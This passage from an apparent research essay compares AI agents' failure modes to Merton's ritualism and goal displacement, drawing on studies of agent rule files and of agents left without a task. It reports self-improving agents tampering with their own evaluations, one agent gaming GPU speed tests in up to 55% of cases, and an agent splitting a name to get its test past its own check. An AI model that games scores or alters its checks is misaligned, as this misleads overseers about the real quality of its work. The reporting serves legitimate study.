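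The false-positive rate applies to single edits, and one iteration may contain many. If an iteration had ten harmless edits like the planted ones, and Luna judged each independently, the chance of at least one false finding would be 1 − 0.937¹⁰, or 48%. Three such edits would give 18%, which is about AFlow's rate, and it would take about 29 to reach ADAS's. Ordinary edits are probably easier to clear than the planted ones, which the researchers designed to closely resemble tampering. Luna also missed a quarter of the actual tampering, and the researchers checked a sample of its findings by hand. So the high rates for ADAS, HyperAgents and DGM probably reflect a good deal of real tampering, while AFlow's could be mostly false findings.

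Selection did not reliably remove the findings. In HyperAgents and DGM, some edits from the first ten iterations were still active in the best agent after 80 to 100 iterations. The records for ADAS don't show which agent descended from which. An altered evaluation that lasts for 80 iterations fails the second condition because it never served the purpose, though it may look like a ritual. It may have lasted because it raised the score, or merely because nothing penalised it.

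Wang, Zhang and Shao counted an edit as tampering whatever the model intended and whether or not the edit helped the agent, and even a careless gap in the records counted, so these figures are not rates of metric gaming. Still, 50% of the findings in HyperAgents and 41% in ADAS were breaches of procedural integrity, in which an edit broke the procedure governing a calculation or a decision. A ritualist would have kept to that procedure. But they looked only for broken obligations, and an agent that faithfully runs tests on a dead page breaks none. The audit therefore shows that these systems tamper, but not that tampering is more common than ritualism.

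### Innovation or goal displacement

In Merton's typology, an innovator accepts the goal but drops the approved means, and metric gaming looks like a clear case. Merton wrote that innovators use forbidden but often effective means to attain "at least the simulacrum" of success. He also explained that money suits them well as a symbol of success because it is anonymous and buys the same things whether its owner earned it or stole it. A benchmark score is equally anonymous, since two agents that both report 50% look the same in a table even if one of them altered the scoring.

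The comparison breaks down over what the innovator gains. A thief whose goal was wealth has the money, but the library agent that logs a false 0.9 seconds has not made anything faster. The library adopted the load-time figure to track the page's speed, and the agent now pursues the figure instead of the speed. Merton described this goal displacement in officials, and Bohte and Meier apply the same label to agencies that maximise their measured outputs.

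Both descriptions are correct, because they use "goal" for different things. An agent that games a score is an innovator if "goal" means the score, and has displaced its goal if "goal" means the purpose someone gave it. The four-part test starts from that purpose, so under the test, metric gaming is goal displacement. It is still not ritualism, because the agent has replaced the purpose with a number, not a procedure.

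A defender of the innovation label could object that an agent in a selection loop only ever had the score, never the purpose, so nothing in it was displaced. That may be true of the agent alone. But the developers who built the loop chose the score to serve a purpose, and the loop as a whole now optimizes for the score instead. A government agency can similarly displace its goal even if no clerk in it ever thought about the goal.

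### Opposite predictions about procedure

Merton placed the two faults at opposite extremes, with procedure expendable in one and fixed in the other, so the library has several ways to tell them apart. The table's entries are inferences from the two definitions, and nobody has yet run these trials on a single agent.

| What the library changes | An agent that games the score | A ritualistic agent |
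|---|---|---|
| It scores something else, such as completed searches | Changes its workflow to suit | Keeps its workflow |
| It takes points off for every minute spent on write-ups | Stops writing them | Goes on writing them |
| It hides the scoring code | Games the score less often | Behaves as before |
| It stops scoring and only asks for a fast page | Has no score left to chase | Keeps its workflow |

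Ritualism and metric gaming look alike when a score rewards procedure. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) call an agent's habit of mistaking process for progress "isomorphic" to reward hacking, or gaming a reward. They watched one deployed agent for six weeks and 61 cycles. While the agent's own verdicts rewarded analysis, every evaluated cycle passed but real outcomes stagnated. If analysis had once helped such an agent, its conduct could meet all four conditions of the test for ritualism. But when Park and Choi tied the reward to real outcomes and had a separate process enforce it, the behaviour reversed, as would be expected with metric gaming.

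Park and Choi accept that one deployment can't establish a cause. In their design, the separate evaluator also leaves a rejection notice that the agent has to read before its next cycle. A mildly ritualistic agent that only needed to be told its analysis wasn't helping might also have reversed course. Changing the score without sending a notice would separate the two explanations.

The usual reply to the third view is that one system can show both faults. Merton traced both to being unable to reach the goal by approved means, and his categories don't limit a person to one response. An agent that can't get its load time below 2.6 seconds is in a similar position. It could game the load time and still run its login tests every night, if the tests didn't lower its score.

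There is also a sociological argument that the view misjudges how common each fault is. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* distinguishes organisations that don't follow their own policies from those that follow policies with no clear connection to their goals. Its review of the research concludes that the second problem, a gap between means and ends, is now more widespread and more consequential, and that it makes organisations more complex and draws resources away from their core goals. If agents are similar, gaming may be easier to notice than useless procedure but no more common. That is a large assumption, since the review covers organisations of people.

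A recent system comes close to showing both faults together. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², which rewrites its own code and keeps a new version only if it scores better on data hidden from the agent under revision. The researchers tested several versions on 38 cases of writing fast code for graphics processors, where a gain on an isolated speed test might disappear in real use. The starting agent gamed the speed test in 55% of cases and the final one in 32%, a drop of about nine cases. Gaming therefore became less common over the course of selection, but the sample is small and the researchers couldn't say which changes were responsible.

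The final agent also had a rule for choosing among its own solutions, meant to stop it from picking one that had scored well by luck. The rule subtracted a penalty from each candidate's score but never changed their order, and when the researchers replayed it over the test runs, they found it had never changed a choice. The agent therefore had a useless procedure in addition to gaming about a third of the speed tests, but the procedure was only an excess rule, because it never helped and probably did almost no harm. When one task's scoring script had a fault that the agent might have exploited, the agent repaired the script.

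## Whether the rules agents work under outlive their reasons

AIDE²'s idle rule for choosing among solutions did almost no harm because it was only one rule, whereas the library's agent had 41. Researchers can measure whether working agents end up with files like the library agent's, because many software projects keep a public file of rules, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that their coding agents read at the start of every session. The project's repository, which stores its code and history, records each change to the file as a commit. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, found at least one of the two files in 26.3% of 22,854 popular repositories.

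*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li et al., 2025) studied how projects maintain 2,303 such files. In a random sample of 100 commits made after a file's creation, 66 added instructions, 32 changed existing ones and only 19 deleted any. Projects may be failing to remove old instructions, or they may need more instructions as they grow. Counting edits can't distinguish between these explanations. Doing so requires tracking individual rules from when they are added to when they are removed.

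### Growth, rewrites and regrowth

Chakrabarti did this for 1,867 repositories from the same list. A program split every version of every file into single instructions and matched them from one version to the next, allowing for small rewordings, which produced 247,694 instruction lifetimes. On average, a file's number of instructions more than tripled (+226%), but the median file with more than one version grew only 1.19-fold. Among repositories with several versions, 64.3% gained instructions and 26.6% lost some.

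Instructions were mostly removed in bulk. Chakrabarti calls a commit a rewrite if it removes at least 75% of a file's instructions, and rewrites accounted for 67.2% of all removals. The median rewrite removed 52 instructions and added 12. Only 5.0% of the commit titles mentioned that the file was too long, and none mentioned that the file had stopped working.

After a rewrite, the files started growing again. In the 52 files with at least ten commits on either side of their first rewrite, the number of instructions rose by 2.8% per commit before the rewrite, fell by 73.1% in it, and then rose by 4.8% per commit. Because the files were much smaller after the rewrite, the higher rate added fewer instructions. The ten commits before the rewrite added about 21% of the file's size just before the rewrite, and the ten after added about 12% of that same size. In the 111 files with at least five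 commits on either side, the five commits before added 11% and the five after added 18%. Regrowth was therefore faster than the original growth in percentage terms over both spans, but in number of instructions it was faster only soon after the rewrite.

Some of this regrowth restored instructions that a rewrite had removed. This was true of 60% of the new instructions that restated one the file had held before. At least some of the rules that people removed in bulk were apparently still needed.

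### Why old rules are less likely to go

The deletion hazard, h(a), is the chance that someone deletes a rule at age a, given that it has survived that long. Age is the number of commits to the file since the rule appeared. Chakrabarti left rewrites out of this calculation because nobody judges rules one by one in a rewrite. The hazard falls with age, but we would expect it to rise if people mostly deleted rules because the project had moved on.

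Chakrabarti attributes this to imperfect recall. Whoever adds a rule after a failure knows what it is for, but a few edits later nobody does, and deleting an unexplained rule risks bringing the failure back. Rules therefore build up, which Chakrabarti calls "catastrophic remembering". Removing rules one at a time doesn't reliably show which are needed, because two rules may prevent the same failure, which then returns only when both are gone. A complete check of n rules would require testing 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2.2 trillion for the library's 41 rules. If the reason for a rule is recorded, the maintainer only has to check whether that reason still holds.

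The data also allowed a test of four rival explanations:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules go out of date | Hazard rises with age | Hazard falls |
| The file moves on to new concerns | Hazard rises, whoever is editing | Hazard falls, and a rule's own author deletes it 1.33 times as often as others do |
| Weak rules go early and sound ones remain | Hazard falls, along a particular curve | The curve fits badly by one method and fairly well by another |
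| The same effort is spread over a longer file | The number of deletions stays constant | Doubling the file raises deletions by about two-thirds |

The third explanation matters most for ritualism, because if it is right, the old rules in a file are the good ones. Chakrabarti rejects it because its curve fitted worse than a flat line under the main method. But under a second method, which pooled the repositories differently, the forgetting curve beat it only narrowly, by 0.658 to 0.543 on a measure of fit. The finding about authors also has an innocent interpretation, since people may feel freer to delete their own lines than a colleague's.

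The same data give little support to Crozier's idea that rules lead to more rules. Doubling the number of instructions in a file raised the number added per commit by only about 10%. The files therefore grow because old rules stay in them.

### How forgetting could make a file grow without limit

Suppose that people can still recall a rule's reason at age a with probability e^(−ba), so that the chance falls by the same proportion with every commit. If s is the chance that they would find the rule unnecessary when they do recall its reason, then

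h(a) = s × e^(−ba)

The values fitted to the repositories are s = 0.072 and b = 0.222. The half-life of a reason is therefore ln 2 / 0.222, or 3.1 commits. That can be very short, because Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found a median gap of about one day between commits to a CLAUDE.md file. The hazard falls accordingly:

| Age in commits | Chance of deletion at that commit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8% |
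| 5 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 0.8% |
| 20 | 0.1% |

To last forever, a rule must survive every one of these chances:

S(∞) = (1 − 0.058) × (1 − 0.046) × (1 − 0.037) × … = 0.745

Although the product has infinitely many factors, it doesn't shrink to zero, because the chances of deletion fall so quickly that they add up to only 0.29. So 74.5% of rules are never deleted. If maintainers add A rules per commit, the expected size of the file after t commits is roughly

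A × S(∞) × t

With four new rules per commit, about three stay for good, so the file holds about 300 rules after 100 commits. If a rule's chance of being removed had stayed at 3% per commit regardless of its age, the average rule would last 33 commits and the file would level off at about 133 rules.

The estimate that 74.5% of rules are never deleted leaves out rewrites, which removed about twice as many rules as single deletions did. It also depends on extending the fitted curve far beyond most files' histories. Another falling curve, the Weibull, fitted less well but implies that every rule would eventually be deleted. Most importantly, the 74.5% includes all the rules that a project still needs, so it isn't an estimate of how many are useless.

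Projects could slow the forgetting by writing reasons down, but they rarely do. Zarzycki used a language model to classify instructions and found that 74.0% of those telling the agent what to do gave no reason. Chakrabarti searched for phrases such as "because" and found them in only 0.9% of instructions. The results differ mostly because a keyword search misses reasons phrased in other ways. Files that had ever contained such a phrase were about a third less likely to be rewritten at any given time, but this may be because careful teams both write better files and explain them.

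### An experiment with recorded reasons

To test whether forgetting causes the growth, Chakrabarti built an experiment in which the right set of rules was known. It used IFEval, a benchmark of writing tasks whose requirements a program can check, such as "no commas" or "exactly four paragraphs". Each trial worked like this:

1. The researcher hid the task's detailed instructions and kept only a vague objective, such as drafting a product announcement.
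2. One model, the executor, did the task while following whatever rules the prompt held.
3. A program checked two of the hidden requirements. If one failed, it returned a vague complaint, for example that the word count was off.
4. A second model, the maintainer, could then add or delete rules but not reword them. Each round used a fresh maintainer with no memory of earlier ones.

In one version, the maintainer could attach a comment to each rule. Later maintainers read these comments, but the executor did not. Each comment recorded the failure that led to the rule, a guess about the hidden requirement, what would prove the guess wrong, and which guesses had already failed. Excess size was the number of rules divided by the number in the original instructions, minus one.

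After 51 rounds on 184 tasks, prompts without comments had an average excess size of 211.3%, compared with 1.4% for prompts with comments. Both satisfied 44.0% of the hidden requirements, so the comments helped maintainers remove bad guesses but not make better ones. The files were tiny, with 6.6 rules in the version without comments and 2.2 in the version with them. Neither version learned its task well, since the original instructions satisfied 85.6% of the requirements and an empty prompt satisfied 22.2%.

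Shorter runs of 15 rounds tested what the comments had to contain. Maintainers who wrote comments but never saw them again lost 53.6% of the reduction in size. Maintainers who read comments from unrelated tasks cut as many rules as those who read their own, but their prompts satisfied 5.1 percentage points fewer requirements. So a small file is not enough to show that a maintainer cut the right rules. Replacing the fixed comment format with a free-form narrative lost 99.4% of the reduction. An earlier free-form version had done worse than no notes, because later maintainers read what their predecessors had tried but not how it had turned out, and continued with failing ideas.

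Stronger maintainers ended up with larger prompts. With the executor held fixed and no comments, prompts maintained by Claude Haiku 4.5 ended at 1.7 times the reference size, compared with 3.1 times for Sonnet 5 and 6.7 times for Opus 5. Opus's prompts satisfied only slightly more requirements than Haiku's (45.3% against 40.9%). Comments reduced Opus's excess by 351 percentage points, more than for the other two models, but its prompts were still about 3.2 times the reference size. Better models alone are therefore unlikely to solve the problem, although this comparison used only 64 tasks and one run of each.

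The experiment supports recording reasons as a remedy for excess rules, but it doesn't reproduce the library's problem. The hidden requirements never changed, so no useful rule became useless. Most of the excess rules were presumably guesses that had never worked.

### Pruning real files

Chakrabarti also tried the remedy on 11 real rule files that their projects later rewrote. A model read each repository's history up to the rewrite and reconstructed a reason for every rule. Another model then pruned the old file with or without those reasons. The executor attempted 37 later tasks under each version, and two judge models scored how well its answers followed the rules the project had kept in its rewrite.

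| Version of the file | Average number of rules | Rules satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Old file, before the rewrite | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| The project's own rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Pruned by a model without reasons | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Pruned by a model with reasons | 92.4 | 44.2% |

The third row is the most interesting for ritualism. When the model wasn't given the reasons for the rules, it deleted only about seven per file, and compliance still fell by 4.5 points. With the reasons, it deleted 19 and compliance didn't fall. This is some evidence that a maintainer who doesn't know what the rules are for is right to leave them alone.

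This evidence is weak, though, partly because each model pruned each file only once. The tasks may also have favoured the old file, because they included only those on which its answer passed at least one rule. The judges often disagreed about which rules applied, and in a check of 25 disagreements, a human's labels matched one judge 22 times and the other only twice. The judges also did not test whether the code worked, so their results show how well it followed the rules but not whether it did the task.

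### Whether the files help at all

The drawbacks of a long file have to be weighed against any help it gives the agent. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the coding agent Codex attempted 124 small code changes from 10 repositories, each with and without the project's file. With the file, the median time fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds (28.6%) and the median amount of text the agent produced fell by 16.6%. Lulla and colleagues inspected 50 of the tasks to check that the agent had made real attempts, but did not evaluate whether the changes were correct.

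*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured correctness, using four agents and 138 tasks from 12 repositories. Files written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Files generated by a model lowered it by about 2 points, which could also be chance, and raised the cost by 23%. The agents ran more tests, read more code and used the tools that the files recommended, so they weren't ignoring the files.

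Gloaguen and colleagues also removed whole categories of instructions from the generated files and found no change in results. By the definition used here, the rules in those categories were excess, at least for passing tests. But a rule about the format of commit messages is meant to help the people who read them, and tests of the code don't measure whether it does.

The two studies disagree about effort, which fell in the first and rose in the second. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, suggests that each agent has its own set of borderline tasks, where a little help could decide whether it succeeds, so studies of different agents may reach different conclusions. This might explain differences in success rates, but Lulla and colleagues didn't measure success rates. In 288 runs of Khatri's experiment, Claude Code succeeded 53.3% of the time without a context file and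 55.6% with one, while Codex fell from 58.8% to 56.9%. There were at most 17 tasks per agent, so a real effect of 10 percentage points could have gone undetected.

One rule in Khatri's experiment did seem useful. It warned that a project's full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and its average time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. These results come from only five tasks, but the mechanism is plausible. An overall average can obscure a few useful rules among many that do nothing, which is a good reason to test rules individually before deleting the file.

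### What happens when a rule becomes outdated

None of this shows how often rules lose their reasons. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, found little neglect when they checked 41,090 statements about where files and folders are. They estimated that only 2.2% were wrong. When code moved and made a statement false, maintainers fixed it in 61% of cases, mostly in the same commit.

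Rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts did worse. Existing code already broke 33 of 184 such rules on the day they were written, and nearly all of those 33 stayed broken. But these rules had not outlived their reasons, since many described a design that a team wanted and had not yet reached.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, looked for rules that were no longer needed. The study covers six weeks in one personal repository, where several agents did daily work and every repeatable mistake led to a fix. The total rule text grew from 4,921 words to 17,366. A manual cut reduced it to 11,877, and it then grew by 27%. The author then recreated five old failures, with and without their fixes, three times each on a newer model. The model completed four of the tasks, and in three of those the failure did not return even without the fix.

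But only one of the three clearly tests a written rule. In that case, the agent had once quoted a decision that a later log entry reversed, and without the rule against this, the newer model still read the latest entry first. In another, a written ban on the mistake stayed in place throughout, and in the third, the agent never reached the point where the safeguard would have acted. The fourth failure, outdated counts in the documentation, returned in all three runs without its automatic check. The replays are a reason for caution about evidence like that in *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026), which reports no repeat of any forbidden mistake in 11 sessions, because the mistakes might have stopped without the rules.

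Xu and Wu (2026) tested what agents do when a rule is plainly out of date in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*. They built 40 small projects in which the rule file asked for one convention and all the existing code used another, then asked two agents, Claude Code and Codex, to add a feature. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

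Xu and Wu have a simpler explanation for this behavior, even though the models act much like Merton's official. Developers train models to rank instructions above text returned by tools, so that attackers can't take control through malicious text hidden in a web page. The model receives the rule file as an instruction and the code as tool output. When the researchers added one sentence to the user's instructions giving existing code priority over documentation, the models followed the code in 91.4% of choices and rewrote no working code. An agent presumably also receives its own rule file as an instruction, so the library's agent might drop its login tests if its instructions included a similar sentence about notices in the project's files.

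### Prudence, authorship and the four-part test

The projects gave their agents a purpose, so these cases meet the first condition of the test. The second is harder to establish because people wrote many of the rules. Zarzycki found a marker of AI involvement in 24.5% of commits to rule files. Many tools leave no marker, so the true share is higher, and nobody knows who or what made most of the edits. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository a person approved every change to the rules, and Xu and Wu wrote the outdated files themselves. A project of people and agents could count as a single agent, as an office did in the sociologists' cases, but then any ritualism would belong to the project and not necessarily to the software.

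*Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* offers a case where agents did write the rules.

*Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026) randomly included or left out parts of an agent's self-written playbook to measure how each part affected the results. Some rules that sounded useful did harm. On one set of tasks, the rules required the agent to submit an answer even when the task didn't call for one, which made it fail more often. The model that wrote these rules saw only whether each attempt passed or failed, and it wrote them for a checker it had imagined. When it could see which tests had failed, it wrote no such rules. On a simulated shopping site, harmful rules made the agent recheck or abandon products.

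These rules meet the second condition, since the agent adopted them to serve its purpose, and they had a drawback. They fail the third condition because they never helped. The surplus rules in Chakrabarti's experiment mostly fail it for the same reason. The rule about reversed decisions in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository comes closer, since it may once have prevented a mistake that newer models no longer make. But there is no evidence that keeping it did any harm.

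Under the fourth condition, a maintainer with a long file of unexplained rules often counts as merely cautious, because it has no evidence that any one rule does harm. Replays could provide that evidence cheaply. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi ran 30 replays in ten minutes for about $3.55. If an agent could see from such replays that a failure no longer occurs without its rule, and that the rule takes time from the task, caution would be a poor explanation for keeping the rule. But three runs per rule would be too few for a rare failure.

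## What an agent does with its own rules when no task is set

In most software projects, people wrote many of the rules, so a bloated rule file may reflect their habits more than the agent's. *Is this machine playing?*, an MIT study, largely avoids this problem because its agents wrote all their own notes and programs, apart from a few starting files. These coding agents controlled a body on a simulated island for 30 hours with no task. One built a large program to check its own records, then for most of ten hours ran it about a hundred times an hour without changing it. This looks a lot like the library agent's nights of tests and write-ups, except that the library agent was supposed to be making a search page faster and the island agent had no task.

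### The island and the instructions

The island has platforms of different heights, the tallest called the Spire, along with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents received a text list of objects and positions rather than pictures, and could walk, stop, jump, pick things up, place them and throw them. The researchers also hid a mechanism for the agents to find, in which throwing the rock hard enough produces new cubes.

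Thirteen agents used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, five used Codex with GPT-5.5, and five used Kimi Code with Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot AI. Every hour, the researchers' software ended the session and reset the island, keeping only the agent's folder of files. The folder held an event log, which the agent could add to but not edit, and a knowledge file, which it was instructed to correct when it found a mistake. The agent could also write other notes and programs. Like the library's agent, it began each session with no memory beyond what it had written down.

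The agents had instructions but no task. A read-only persona file described each agent as curious, easily bored and fond of exploring and learning. The system prompt contained standing instructions to keep the workspace "clean and well organized" and to revise its files periodically. Whenever an agent ended its turn, it received an automatic message: "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." The agents could therefore never finish, and tidying files was one of the few activities their instructions specifically mentioned.

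### Thirty hours of the fifth GPT-5.5 agent

The details of individual runs come from a catalogue of 682 episodes, 31 of them from this agent. A language model judge wrote the catalogue, reading each run's logs separately. The researchers asked it to look for play, including "clearly unnecessary" rules an agent invented for itself, so the catalogue probably makes pointless rules look more common than a neutral summary would. They also asked for a narrative style, and words such as "liturgy" and "constitution" come from the judge rather than the agent.

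The agent spent its first hour exploring. It carried the ring towards the Spire and settled for leaving it on a slope. It tried to build a step up to a ledge, and it threw a cube at the ring to see whether hitting it would score points. It made 23 new cubes by throwing the rock.

By the start of the second hour, the reset had removed those cubes. The agent decided to treat the island as a clean run and keep it that way. It walked to the ring, stopped 3.0 units away, confirmed that it could pick the ring up, and left it there. It never handled an object again. This decision protected very little, because the island reset every hour whatever the agent did. The agent later wrote a command for placing objects, but tested it only in ways that could not work, such as without login details.

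This left it with walking and paperwork. It mapped routes across the island, and accepted a route only after walking it in both directions without missing a point. It also wrote a validator, a program that checked whether its files were in order, and kept adding rules to it:

- In hour 4, the validator began to require that the latest snapshot of the island show twelve cubes, one ring, one rock and the agent's body at exactly the centre. The validator therefore failed unless the body was standing in the right place.
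- In hour 5, the agent banned real web addresses and session codes from its documents. It came back to this finished check ten more times within the hour to cover more formats, although it was the only user of the documents.
- In hour 8, it noticed that a note gave the wrong number of tests, and made the validator compare the two. Every new test now required an edit to the note as well, and by hour 10 the count had gone from 57 to 75.
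- From hour 12, it wrote rules about how the validator's own code should look. By hour 15 there were 23 of them.

Some of this checking found real faults. In hour 13 the agent planned a route between every pair of its 26 endpoints, 676 combinations, and noticed a 15-unit gap in its map. It walked the gap and added it to the map. In hour 15 it redrew every saved snapshot, and one failed because of a bug. But in hour 16 it wrote rules against faults it had just ruled out. It suspected that its code contained a duplicate function, found none, and banned duplicate functions anyway. It also checked the order in which its programs loaded other code, judged it "already sane", and made a rule about it.

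The agent was willing to change its rules. In hour 7 its body stopped 0.23 units short of the centre and moved no closer, so the agent worked out a way to overshoot and drift back. In hour 8 the check failed over a few hundredths of a unit, and the agent decided to allow 0.25 units. In hour 10 the check failed again, so the agent widened the allowance to 0.35 and left a note warning later sessions not to tighten it.

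The agent also retracted a rule completely. In hour 7 it banned its programs from containing the name of a command it no longer wanted to use. The check for this immediately flagged its own test, which had to contain the name. The agent split the name in half to get the test past the check, and wrote a note telling later sessions to do the same. Within the hour it replaced the rule with one that looked for actual uses of the command, and withdrew the note.

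Merton's bureaucratic virtuoso, who never forgets a rule, would presumably have done neither. The agent revised these rules because their failures drew its attention. A rule against duplicate functions will always pass in a program that has none, as the library's login tests always did, and nothing then prompts the agent to ask whether it needs the rule.

### Ten hours with almost nothing left to check

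After hour 16 the agent stopped changing the validator. Its size was 248,458 bytes at the end of every hour from 16 to 26. In place of new checks, the agent settled into a cycle:

1. It chose a theme for an audit.
2. It ran some checks that changed nothing.
3. It ran the validator.
4. It searched for leftover files.
5. It added a line to its log.
6. It ran the validator again, because the log had changed.

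At about a hundred runs an hour, the agent ran the same program somewhat fewer than a thousand times. Its other checks also became less meaningful. It compared a snapshot with itself. In hour 24 it copied one unchanged document under 24 different names, confirmed that each copy matched, and deleted the copies.

In hour 20 even the audits tapered off. After thirteen log entries, the agent started answering the automatic message with "No-op. Clean checkpoint stands", which it repeated several hundred times. When the hour ended, a new session read the files and resumed the audits as often as before. It had a log full of audits but no memory of running out of things to do. This fits the idea that a habit can pass from one session to the next through notes, although the same model with an empty log might have behaved the same way.

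The agent kept adding rules during these hours, but outside the validator. It wrote a rule against putting temporary files outside its workspace, broke it several times, and tightened it. After deleting a file it was still comparing, it wrote a rule to finish comparing before deleting, then repeated the comparison for practice even though it had already passed. After adding a log line in the wrong place, it wrote a rule about where log lines go. Each of these rules addressed a mistake in the auditing itself, much as the library agent's weekly review existed only to maintain its template.

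The auditing turned up one surprise in hour 27, when a comparison showed that ten of the twelve cubes had moved by up to 3.69 units while the agent stood still. The number of cubes had not changed, and the validator had no check that compared positions. The agent updated its snapshot to match and added the missing check, which brought the validator to 251,047 bytes, but it did not investigate what had moved the cubes. The new check failed at the start of each of the three remaining sessions, and each time the agent first updated the snapshot again.

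Notes in the catalogue mark three of these facts as independently verified: the validator's size, the 24 names in hour 24, and the copied document staying unchanged from hour 20 to hour 26. The notes don't identify the verifier, who may have been the judge checking its own earlier reading, since its form had a space for comments. The remaining details, including the number of validator runs per hour and the agent's reasons, depend on that reading. The judge's instructions also limited it to episodes with visible action on the island, but several of its entries for this agent, such as one about file permissions, contain none. The researchers have released the transcripts, so others can check.

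### The same habits in other GPT-5.5 runs

The five GPT-5.5 agents started from identical files and had no contact, so any habits they share can't have come from inherited notes. Four of the five made rules about where the body had to end up after an excursion. The fourth agent wrote the same kind of check as the fifth, a test that walked the body to the centre and passed only if it arrived. In hour 16 the body got stuck among some cubes on the way, so the agent carried one aside and ran the test again.

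The fourth agent also set out four cubes as markers towards the edges of the island. Every reset put them back, so the agent carried them out again in 29 consecutive sessions, walking about 400 metres each time. Nothing used the markers except the checks it had written to confirm they were there. At first it required each cube to be in exactly the recorded position, and in hour 11 it laid one cube six times. Later it made the rule easier to satisfy by recording wherever a cube came to rest as the correct position. But each cube settled a little beyond the point the agent aimed for, and the next session aimed for the new position, so the markers moved outwards. One drifted 37 units, and others fell off the island.

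The second agent's behaviour comes closest to the library's case. It was trying to climb a summit called the Peak, so it placed cubes as steps and wrote a command to rebuild them after each reset. This worked for a while, but by hour 11 a jump the climb depended on no longer succeeded. After a failed attempt in hour 16, the agent rebuilt the steps in each of the next four hours without trying the climb.

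The agent had also written a rule that the rebuilding could start only within 12 units of the centre. In hour 20 it was 16.5 units away, so it walked to the centre, and the command then sent it back out to a cube it had just left. It often made a similar detour before climbing, although in hour 7 it had skipped this and reached the Peak anyway. In hour 30 it walked around the rim to satisfy its rule. A few minutes later it opened the file containing the rule to edit something else and left the rule unchanged.

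The third agent stored its routes as lists of coordinates and could follow them without markers, but it still carried cubes to fixed spots to mark them. In hour 15 a marker blocked its own route, and the agent worked out a way around it. When the same thing happened an hour later, the agent removed the marker and changed its notes to leave that spot empty. The first agent shows the pattern least. It arranged cubes on landmarks and toured the island saying "Begin", the word that opened each session, mostly to see whether anything would happen.

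As a group, the Codex agents spent more time resting or working on their files than acting on the island. Their two memory files grew more slowly than those of the Claude Code agents, but that comparison leaves out programs such as the validator, where the fifth agent kept most of its rules.

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, also found that behaviour without a task depends heavily on the model. In 18 runs with six models, agents with lasting memory either produced long projects, investigated their own thinking or theorised about their own nature. Some models did the same thing in every run, but with about three runs per model, some of that consistency could be luck. On the island, each model ran inside its own company's coding assistant, with that assistant's default instructions, so the paperwork could come from Codex as much as from GPT-5.5.

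### What the Opus agents learned, including some things that were false

The Opus agents also made rules for themselves, but they varied their activities far more. In one recording on the replay page for *Is this machine playing?*, an agent climbs hills, draws patterns with cubes and invents rough versions of bowling and basketball. Another agent drew a figure on the ground in 25 consecutive sessions, but each time it read its list of earlier figures and chose one it had not drawn.

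The agents also audited themselves. One agent recorded that it could juggle two cubes, then ran a longer test and counted 50 successful cycles in 2.4 seconds. A single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall, so the agent realised that it had been grabbing the cubes back just after letting go. It cancelled the record, added a proper wait between cycles, managed ten real ones in 30.7 seconds, and corrected its notes. This agent learned from its test that something it believed was wrong, whereas the fifth GPT-5.5 agent ran hundreds of checks whose results it could have predicted.

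One of the Kimi agents revised one of its rules and overapplied another. It had written a rule that a ninth cube always brings down a tower, but in hour 16 it tested the rule, reached ten cubes, and rewrote it. It had also started turning cubes by 45 degrees to build towers, and it went on turning nearly every cube for 25 hours, including single cubes with nothing on top, where the turn was unnecessary but harmless.

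To test whether the Opus agents had learned anything useful, the researchers gave each of the 13 a goal and one hour on a fresh island, and compared them with 13 new agents that had empty memory files. When the goal was to build as many five-cube towers as possible, 8 of the experienced agents built more than two, compared with only 2 of the new agents. The experienced agents also put an average of 10.3 objects on the Spire, while the new agents averaged 3.5. In a contest to build the tallest tower, however, the two groups did about equally well, and two experienced agents did worse than every new one.

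The researchers suspected false beliefs. To test this, they chose three agents, erased every mention of one piece of knowledge from each agent's memory files, and ran the edited and unedited versions five times on each task.

| What they erased | What changed |
|---|---|
| How to make new cubes by throwing the rock | The agent built about two towers instead of six |
| A false belief that throwing cubes works better than placing them for towers | The agent built taller towers |
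| How to throw higher by jumping first | The first cube took 19 minutes to reach the Spire instead of 60 seconds, but the agent got more objects onto the Spire in total |

A fourth agent, whose files the researchers left alone, had marked as "verified" that jumping lifts the body by only about two centimetres, and had added advice not to waste time on climbing. Other agents climbed by jumping throughout, but this one never stepped onto a raised platform in 30 hours or in the tests afterwards. Because it had told itself not to try, it was unlikely to find evidence that it was wrong.

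The belief about throwing cubes harmed the task, but as far as anyone knows it had never helped, so it doesn't meet the third condition of the test for ritualism. The jumping throw is more interesting because it was a real skill. The researchers think that without it the agent went back to carrying objects up and placing them, which is slower but more reliable. If so, this is close to Merton's trained incapacity, in which a method that works well for one job keeps someone from using a better method for another. The evidence is limited, though, because the researchers chose the three agents, and one of the twelve comparisons across four tasks could easily look significant by chance.

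The GPT-5.5 agents were not given such tests, so nobody knows whether the fifth agent's maps and checks would have helped it with a real task, or whether it would have dropped its audits if given one.

### Two readings under the four-part test

Whether the fifth agent's audits count as ritualism depends mostly on what its purpose was.

| Condition | If it had no purpose | If its purpose was to explore |
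|---|---|---|
| Someone gave it a purpose | No | Yes, in the persona file |
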